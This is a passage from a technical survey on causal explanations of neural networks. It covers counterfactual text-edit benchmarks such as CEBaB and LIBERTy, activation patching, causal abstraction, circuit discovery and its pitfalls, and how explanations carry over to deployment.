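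They tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary photos, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased networks changed their prediction and the unbiased one did not. The effect scores for this picture were still similar (0.0099 for the unbiased network, 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the others), because the unbiased network's confidence in "dog" also fell. The scores differed more across all the dark cats in the test set, at 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats, and 0.0031 for the one trained on light cats. Darkening the background of the dog picture had a much smaller effect, 0.0006 at most, but it was statistically significant for all three networks, so the significance test is a poor guide to whether a property matters much.

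Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and heat maps predict whether an intervention would change a network's decision. On the biased networks, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, and no heat-map method exceeded 68%. But they calculate the score from the network's outputs during that same intervention, so it already contains much of the information it is used to predict.

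The effect of a concept can sometimes be measured without generated edits. For skin-lesion classifiers, Penzel and Denzler blended the coloured patches that appear in many photos of harmless moles into photos of melanoma. A network trained with patches on half of its harmless moles then classified the melanomas as harmless. They also recorded real interventions by filming a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. The image-and-text model CLIP matched each toy to its name best from the side and worst from the front or back. Because the toy itself stayed the same, this result did not depend on the accuracy of an image editor. Their method requires the user to name the property in advance, and they report cases in which the editing model failed to make the requested change.

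### Changing a concept in a text

Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. The resulting dataset, CEBaB, contains 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect had its intended new value.

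This lets researchers compare an edit's effect on a network with its effect on readers. When an edit turned bad food into good food, readers' ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average, and the predictions of BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on the reviews, rose by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues describe the effects as well aligned, which is fair for food and noise, but BERT's response to service was 45% larger than the readers'. The outcome is also narrow, because the ratings come from people who read the edited text rather than from diners who got better service.

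Human edits are expensive, so CEBaB's main use is to test cheaper methods against them. Four kinds matter here:

- A language model can write the edit. Gat and colleagues tell it which concept to change and which to leave alone.
- Matching looks for an existing text that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. The estimate is the difference between the two predictions.
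- Erasure removes the concept from the network's internal representation of the text, for example by deleting the directions from which a linear classifier can read it. This can estimate the effect of not mentioning service, but not of good service replacing bad. (The next section covers interventions inside the network in general.)
- Concept attribution finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept, then divides credit among the concepts, for example with Shapley values.

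Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a crude form of matching, which picked a random review with the desired predicted values for the four aspects. Matching beat nearly all of the published methods, and only two equalled it on any measure.

Gat and colleagues found that edits by language models gave much better estimates than matching. Across five networks, the average error was between 0.28 and 0.32 for edits, 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for a random match, where zero would mean that the estimate equalled the effect of the human edit. The best matching method used an encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors, which they trained to place each review near language-model edits of it. This method was up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits. Matching with an encoder trained only to predict the star rating was no better than random, at 0.66. This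 is probably because such an encoder places reviews with similar ratings close together, and a match with the same rating makes the effect look small.

### Separating a concept from its wording

Editing a text to change a concept also changes its wording, and language models can be sensitive to both. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

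Yang and colleagues propose comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, because paraphrases that change more tokens also alter more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of altered answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens went from 5% to 60%. They then repeated an earlier study of two Llama models, which had reported that gender and writing style affected medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the smaller model and a style edit that added exclamations and words like "really".

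A null result here means that an effect can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording, not that it doesn't exist. The medical tests used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning overstates the effect of rewording. The result also depends on the measure. Rewording pushes some predictions up and others down, so it tends to cancel out of an average concept effect, but it always adds to a count of changed answers. Yang and colleagues did find a gender effect when they measured direction. Swapping the gender in professional biographies to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5. This shift was consistent across thousands of biographies, but the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing.

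### LIBERTy: texts with a known origin

CEBaB treats human edits as the true counterfactuals, although an editor can only guess what the reviewer would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guess by defining the process that produces the texts. They write structural equations for the concepts, draw the noise, and have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text. GPT-4o also receives a persona (invented facts about the writer) and a template taken from real texts or built from a bank of questions. It runs at temperature zero to remove randomness from its choice of words. To get a counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recompute the others and have GPT-4o write the text again. This is the usual three-step procedure for counterfactuals, except that the noise is already recorded and doesn't have to be inferred.

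They built three datasets:

- In interviews with nurses, the network predicts whether a nurse will experience workplace violence. The causal graph is adapted from an epidemiological study in Minnesota.
- In medical forum posts, it predicts whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Here the outcome causes the concepts, since each disease produces symptoms.
- In personal statements for job applications, it rates the candidate. Gender, race and age affect the rating only through education, experience and other qualifications.

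One of their examples shows how a change spreads. In the nurse data, the department is

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D),$$

where $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a code for race, and the result is limited to values from 0 to 3. James is an African American man ($R = 0$) who works in psychiatry ($D = 2$). If his noise term was 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2. For a woman with the same noise the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The counterfactual interview is therefore with a woman in intensive care.

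Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the task, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without training. They scored explanations in two ways. Error distance averages three measures of how far the estimated effect is from the true individual effect on the prediction. Order-faithfulness, which develops an idea from Gat and colleagues, uses only the ranking. For two changes $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the same text, it is the share of output classes for which

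$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{ICaCE}(c_1) - \mathrm{ICaCE}(c_2)\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(M(c_1) - M(c_2)\big),$$

where $M$ is the explanation's estimate. An explanation can have the scale completely wrong and still get a perfect score of 1, which is useful for methods that only claim to say which concept matters more.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
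| Matching, encoder trained on the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
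| Erasure (forum posts, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The eighth method, a form of concept attribution called ConceptSHAP, gives only one overall ranking of the concepts. It scored between 0.33 and 0.45 on getting that ranking right, while the best matching method scored between 0.78 and 0.88.

The averages overstate the winning method's lead. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, and its best results by far are for explaining another DeBERTa model trained to do the same. On GPT-4o, it beats the next method by 0.04. For personal statements judged by GPT-4o, edits by a language model had a lower error, 0.43 against 0.50. An error as low as 0.34 is therefore unlikely when explaining a large model that someone else trained.

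### Why the ranking reversed

On CEBaB, edits by a language model did clearly better than matching. On LIBERTy, they did worse than every kind of matching, and their order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what guessing each sign would give. Toker and colleagues think that CEBaB favored methods that imitate human edits. Both people and language models change a short review by editing as little as possible, so their versions agree whether or not either reflects what would have happened. On LIBERTy, the correct counterfactual follows from equations that the editing model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) never saw. Matches come from the same generating process as the original text, so they reflect those equations without anyone having to specify them.

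James's interview supports this account. An editor told to make him a woman would change the name and the pronouns. The prompt says that gender may affect the department, but nobody could tell from the interview that this nurse would have ended up in intensive care as a woman. CEBaB asked its editors to hold everything else constant, while LIBERTy lets it change in response, so the reversal comes partly from measuring two different effects.

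The results on the forum posts are harder to explain this way. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so a minimal edit should be nearly right, but edits did worst on these posts, with an error of 0.67. Something other than the causal graph must contribute, and wording is an obvious candidate. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, and in the published examples it rephrases whole sentences that have nothing to do with the changed concept. In one example, James "initially trained as an RN" (registered nurse), while his female counterpart started with a lower licence, although both now hold the same one. LIBERTy counts the effect of these unrelated changes as part of the concept's effect, and Toker and colleagues did not compare it with the effect of a paraphrase. GPT-4o also wrote the matches, whereas the edits mix in Gemini's style.

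The results for matching are not stable either. Toker and colleagues say that their results agree with the earlier ones, but an encoder trained on the outcome was the best choice on LIBERTy and no better than random on CEBaB. They chose their editing prompt as the best of four, although another had a slightly lower error in their own comparison (0.54 instead of 0.57). That difference is too small to explain the reversal. A newer editing model might matter more, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and all five models being explained date from 2024 or earlier.

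A minimal edit tested against paraphrases still seems better for an auditor who wants to know whether the word "she" lowers a score, because the rest of the text needs to stay the same. LIBERTy's ranking is more relevant to someone asking how the network would have scored a person if their life had gone differently.

### The effect on the prediction and the effect on the outcome

Because Toker and colleagues wrote the equations, they can also calculate how much each concept really affects the outcome. They measure both effects by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three classes, so the largest possible value is 2.

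| Data | Concept | True effect on the outcome | Qwen | DeBERTa | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Nurses | Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Nurses | Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Nurses | Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Job candidates | Gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Job candidates | Race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
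| Job candidates | Education | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

After training on the data, Qwen came close to the true effects for nurses. For job candidates, it still underestimated the effect of education by 40%, and only 49% of its predictions were correct. DeBERTa was much closer on education, but its response to a nurse's department was half as strong as it should have been. A correct explanation of either network would therefore give a wrong idea of what affects the outcome, even though both learned from records that these equations produced.

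Toker and colleagues attribute the low figures for Llama and GPT-4o on gender, race and age to training that discourages models from using such attributes. The full results only weakly support this. Llama's figures for nurses lie between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including the department, so it was insensitive to all of them. GPT-4o responded weakly to gender and age, but it also responded weakly to licence type and years in the job, and its response to race was larger than the true effect. Changing a nurse's race often changes the department as well, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department, so even this may not be a response to race as such. Neither model had seen the data, so there was no reason to expect them to reproduce its equations. Sums of absolute changes also hide direction, so a network that got an effect backwards could have a perfect score.

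The true effects come from invented equations. Those for job candidates, for instance, code race from 0 to 3 and add the code to the formula for education. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to match the model it explains, whatever the model learned from, so a test doesn't need a realistic graph. This is right about any single score, but the disagreement with CEBaB shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the data. The texts are also artificial. Human checkers found them fluent and plausible but could identify only 85% of the intended concept values in the personal statements. Real applicants may also express the same concepts differently, a problem covered in the discussion of deployment below.

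For the forum posts, Toker and colleagues leave the true effects blank because the disease causes the symptoms. Under their equations, all of these effects are zero. Taking away a patient's sensitivity to light does nothing to the migraine, but it changed DeBERTa's probabilities by 0.69 in total and GPT-4o's by 0.88. It is sensible for the models to respond to a symptom, but neither figure is a guide to treating a migraine.

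## Intervening on components inside the network

Editing an input shows how a network responds, but not how it computes the response. Two networks can give the same prediction for every input and still work differently inside. One network for the company's form might store $h_1 = C$ and $h_2 = E$ and return $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$. Another might store $h_1 = C + E$ and $h_2 = C - E$ and return $0.5h_1$. Every applicant gets the same score from both, so the methods described so far can't distinguish them. Setting $h_2$ to zero reveals the difference, because Dana's score then falls from 2 to 0.5 in the first network but stays at 2 in the second.

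Experiments on components inside a network support claims only about the model, but these claims can help people edit it or predict how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. The experiments can also lead to wrong conclusions about the model itself.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace an internal value with one that carries no information about the current input, often zero or the value's average over many inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero poorly justified unless it is the component's normal resting value. Averaging can also produce values that never occur in the network. If the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, for example, their average is at the centre.

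Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from another run. In Mueller's example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The managers" and records the value of one component. They then run it on "The manager", insert the recorded value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. They usually measure the change in the difference between the logits for "is" and "are", which are the scores the model gives these words before converting scores to probabilities. If the patch moves the difference toward "are", the component affects the choice of verb on these prompts.

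Patching works in two directions. Corrupting (or noising) inserts a value from the altered prompt into the original run, to test whether the answer depends on that component. Restoring (or denoising) inserts a value from the original prompt into the altered run, to test whether the component is enough to bring the original answer back. The results can disagree. Suppose two units are both active on the original prompt and both inactive on the altered one:

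| Rule for the original answer | Corrupt one unit | Restore one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | Answer stays | Answer returns |
| Both units are needed | Answer is lost | Answer does not return |

A successful restoring patch therefore doesn't show that the component is necessary, and a successful corrupting patch doesn't show that it is sufficient.

### A patch worked by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to patch by hand. The input is two pairs of numbers, which here are all 0 or 1. The network has to determine whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning the numbers match in both or differ in both. Psychologists have used a version of this task with shapes and faces to study abstract thought in infants and animals.

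The network's first four units are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Four more units combine these values, and the output works out to

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big), \qquad d_1 = h_1 + h_2, \quad d_2 = h_3 + h_4.$$

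An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no.

Someone might conjecture that the network compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. If so, $h_3$ and $h_4$ should hold the result for the second pair. To test this, we copy them from run B into run A:

| Run | Input | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
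| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| A, with $h_3$ and $h_4$ from B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The conjecture predicts this result. The first pair in run A differs, and the patch makes the network treat the second pair as if it differed too. Since neither original run gave "yes", the patch can't simply have carried over run B's answer.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The earlier test of a network that adds three numbers was another example. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention in an agreed set has matching effects on both:

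$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ maps the network's internal state to the algorithm's. When the match is imperfect, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

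The single patch in the table shows only that changing these two values in this way changes the answer on this input. It doesn't show that $h_4$ alone stores the comparison, even though only $h_4$ changed, because the difference would have been in $h_3$ if run B's second pair had been 1, 0 instead of 0, 1. The result also fits both "the second pair differs" and "the fourth number is larger than the third", so further swaps are needed to determine what the values mean. Of the three conditions Geiger and colleagues set for saying that a component represents a property, a patch mainly tests whether the network uses the component's information about the property. The other two are that the component carries this information and that it can sometimes get the property wrong.

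Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. When researchers trained a network on the task with pairs, they could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the space of activations with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a change of coordinates under which swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. This helps with the second applicant network, where no unit stores training, but $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ equals $C$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ equals $E$. Patching these combinations changes the score exactly as patching the separate units does in the first network. Whether the two networks implement the same algorithm therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we allow.

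### Circuits and their rivals

Researchers often want to find every component involved in a behaviour, not just test one. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The circuit they found consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some, called Name Movers, copy a name to the output. Others, called S-Inhibition heads, make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name, so the model outputs "Mary".

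Automated methods usually start with the whole network and remove components for as long as the output stays close to the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example that shows how misleading the result can be. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

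The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with the same operation, and everything cancels except $x_2$.

Component $v_1$ alone gives the right output, as do $v_2$ with $v_4$ and three other pairs, so five circuits work and contain nothing superfluous. A search that removes one component at a time finds none of them. It can discard $v_6$ but then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five components changes the output. Joshi and colleagues' warning against calling a set of components "the circuit" applies here even though we know everything about the network.

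### Causes that a search can miss

Mueller describes two general problems with finding causes by changing one thing at a time. One is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the effect, as Suzy's and Billy's throws would be if both rocks hit the bottle together. In a network, two units might feed a third whose value is $b = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves $b$ at 1, so a search that ablates one unit at a time would discard both.

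A related problem, preemption, occurs when one component suppresses a backup. Let $a_1 = 1$, let the backup be $a_2 = 1 - a_1$, and let $b = a_1 + a_2$. If we ablate $a_1$, the backup switches on and $b$ stays at 1. Ablating $a_2$ also leaves $b$ unchanged because $a_2$ is already 0, so ordinary ablation misses both components. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds the main component and misses the backup, which is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. Holding $a_2$ at its actual value of 0 while ablating $a_1$ reveals that $b$ depends on $a_1$. Halpern's definition of a cause uses a contingency in the same way.

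When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had already found backups of this kind in language models, but he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneously redundant components in a large language model. He thought that effects usually add up, so each component's contribution can be detected. To reduce the risk of missing causes, he recommends varying the prompts and patching in both directions, because inserting a redundant unit may have a clear effect even when removing it does not. Testing every combination of components would be more reliable but would take far too long.

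The other problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks, and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. In a network, let $a$ store an applicant's training, let $b = a + E$, and let the output be $b - a$. For Dana, $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and the output is 3. Raising $a$ by 1 raises $b$ by 1, and raising $b$ alone by 1 raises the output by 1. But raising $a$ and letting $b$ respond leaves the output at 3.

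A search that keeps only components that affect the final output may therefore omit the steps that produce an important intermediate value. Mueller found an example in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained where the feature came from. When Mueller traced the causes of that feature instead of the final output, he found detectors for single numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects. Including every such local cause would make most circuits unreadable, so how many to keep depends on the purpose. Someone pruning a network can ignore more of them than someone predicting how it will generalize.

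### Internal states the network never enters

Interventions inside a network can create unrealistic internal states, just as changes to its input can create unrealistic inputs. In the network that compares pairs, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are never both positive, because one requires $x_3$ to be larger than $x_4$ and the other requires the reverse. Each averages 0.25 over the 16 possible inputs. If we put these averages into run A, $d_2$ becomes 0.5, the output becomes 0, and the answer changes to yes. Setting both units to zero changes nothing, since they were already zero. The apparent importance of the two units on this input therefore depends on the choice of ablation, and the large effect comes from a state that no input produces.

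*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often put a network into states it does not reach naturally. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping coordinates between enough natural states eventually leads outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In tests on real models, three widely used kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, all produced states measurably different from the natural ones.

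Such a state is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to that input doesn't change the result. A later layer may also respond only to whether a value is positive, so an unusual size doesn't matter. Even then, whether the state is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect the output can still alter the steps in between.

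Grant and colleagues construct a case in which the experiment misleads. A layer has four values, and three units read them:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the states $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit $u_3$ is zero for all four states. An experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the state $(0,0,1,0)$. The answer changes to A as hoped, but only because $u_3$ rises to 0.5, which is a pathway that the network never uses.

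A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend this network with a third answer that depends on another value, $v$. The patch lowers the threshold above which the network gives this answer from $v = 1.25$ to $v = 0.75$, so an experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

One suggested safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In this example, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and the answer no longer changes to A. That failure is weak evidence about the original direction, because a mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural. Here the new state is exactly halfway between the two class A states, yet the network classifies it as B. Grant and colleagues, however, take the failure as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state.

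Grant and colleagues' main remedy is a penalty during DAS training that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the variable values the patch was meant to produce. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulated task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting maps also worked better on classes not used to train them. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that closeness reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways, and they have no general way to identify which departures are harmful.

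### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS normally looks for a linear change of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction the definition is nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

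- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can encode unlimited information. The alignment map, which is the change of coordinates, first rewrites the activations so that every coordinate identifies the entire input. When the experimenter swaps a coordinate between two runs, the result is a combination of codes that no input produces, but it still determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The map is in effect a lookup table of these answers, because it assigns each combination to unused activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.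 Every combination can have its own activations because there are only countably many combinations and uncountably many suitable activations.

Requiring patched states to be close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues propose, probably would not block the construction, even though it relies on states that the network never enters. In a continuous network, any natural state that clearly leads to the right answer has infinitely many nearby states that the network never enters and that also lead to that answer.

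The theorem assumes a network that does its task, but Sutter and colleagues also found matches in networks that don't. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the pairs task in networks with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, they reached 100% for untrained language models of several sizes. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that never learned the task. High accuracy with such a map is therefore not evidence that a network implements the algorithm.

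One reply is to restrict which maps are allowed, as Geiger and colleagues do by defining implementation relative to a class of maps. Linear maps are the usual choice, and in the sentence experiment they came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model. But linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and researchers have found small recurrent networks that violate it. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps for their own task but say they can't justify the preference formally. Their linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, which suggests that even linear maps can add something that was not in the network.

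Another reply is to test whether the map generalizes. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low, as it would be for a lookup table. The test has to change something that matters, though, because the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names. It is also useful to run the search on an untrained copy of the network, because if it succeeds there too, success on the trained network means little.

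### How components combine

Even when researchers have found the right components, patching them one at a time may not reveal how they work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which explanations such experiments can tell apart. Suppose component A has the value $a$ and feeds component B, whose value is normally $b = a$, and both are 0 in the original run. If we patch A, B recomputes, so the two values stay equal. If we patch B, $a$ stays at 0. Now compare two rules for the output:

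$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + a(b - a)$$

The extra term is zero whenever $a = b$ or $a = 0$, so the rules agree on every state these patches reach. If we patch both components at once, to $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, one rule gives 3 and the other gives 4.

Kadu and colleagues prove that for linear connections like this one, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of cubic rules undetermined with two components, and 71.4% with five. With the normalization steps they analysed, however, single patches can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and with softmax, which attention heads use to set their weights, single patches miss no polynomial terms. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches never left a cubic rule completely undetermined. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean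 square, when the researchers patched both components together.

They therefore recommend measuring the interaction directly. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when A has the replacement value $u$ and B has the replacement value $v$, with 0 standing for the original value:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

If $T = 0$, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. With $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the simple rule above gives $T = 3 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 0$, and the other rule gives $T = 4 - 0 - 2 + 0 = 2$.

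In GPT-2 small, the interaction between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers was small. It was typically 2.62% of a Name Mover's usual effect in the median run, although the largest value in each run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small interaction. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise. The experiment fixed the Name Movers' outputs, so it did not test how S-Inhibition heads change those outputs.

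Two other preregistered hypotheses failed. Kadu and colleagues expected circuits found with each of two families of interventions to become much less faithful under the other. The drop in faithfulness did not meet their criterion, and the circuits had largely the same components. They also expected projections that relate activations to the model's vocabulary to have distinctive blind spots, but a random projection had weakly tested directions too, and the data covered only one model and one task. The first failure is mildly reassuring for people who only want to know which components matter. The ambiguity that Kadu and colleagues proved concerns how components combine, which a list of components does not describe.

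### Guarantees over a range of values

The experiments above test a finite number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software, which can prove that a property holds throughout a continuous range. One of their guarantees requires a circuit $C$ to satisfy

$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f(x)\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z}).$$

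Here $\bar{C}$ is the set of components outside the circuit, and $\alpha$ ranges over all the values they can take on inputs in the region $\mathcal{Z}$. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the full network's output whichever of these values we insert. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy of the circuit and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A similar guarantee covers a range of inputs with the inserted values held fixed.

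The network that compares pairs shows why it matters to check a circuit over a range of inputs. Suppose a circuit for run A leaves out $h_3$ and $h_4$ by fixing them at zero. It gives the same answer as the network on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. But if $x_3$ and $x_4$ can differ slightly, the network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01 - 1.99\,d_2)$, which reaches zero when they differ by about 0.005. Beyond that, the network's answer is yes, while the circuit's is still no. In experiments on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues likewise found that circuits chosen by sampling could become unfaithful under tiny perturbations.

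Such a guarantee covers only the chosen range and tolerance, so it doesn't establish whether a circuit holds on other prompts. The inserted values also come from a different run than the circuit's own values, so the network may still never produce that combination itself. A proof of faithfulness also doesn't make a circuit unique. In the toy network with six components, all five minimal circuits would pass on every possible input, because the components each one leaves out always cancel.

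## Deciding whether an explanation should carry over to deployment

Suppose the company has established that one more unit of code activity raises an applicant's score by 0.5, and now puts the network to use. People are likely to extend this claim in four ways: to new applicants, to a retrained network or a larger system that contains the network, to applicants whose code activity reaches the form by a different route, and to applicants' skill instead of their scores. Each extension needs different assumptions, so the claim can hold for one and fail for another.

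### The same network on new applicants

To find out how the network responds to a new applicant's form, the company needs only the form. The weights are the same, so the company can change the code activity box, rerun the network and compare the scores. It doesn't need to know how or why the new applicants differ from the old ones. The effect is 0.5 again for the linear network and may be different for a nonlinear one, but the same test will measure it.

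Average effects are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose that in a nonlinear network, a unit of code activity adds 0.1 to the scores of junior applicants and 0.4 to those of senior ones. If 80% of applicants are junior, the average effect is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. If only 30% are junior after deployment, it is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.31$. The average nearly doubles even though the network hasn't changed.

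Interventional Shapley values can also change, because they compare each input with a reference distribution. Suppose publishing code becomes fashionable, and everyone's code activity rises by one unit without any change in skill. A new applicant submits the same form as Ben, with $C = 1$ and $E = 2$, and gets the same score of 1.5. The new applicant's code activity contributes $0.5 \times (2 - 0) = 1.0$ relative to the old applicants, but $0.5 \times (2 - 1) = 0.5$ relative to the new ones. Both figures are correct, but only the second compares him with his competitors.

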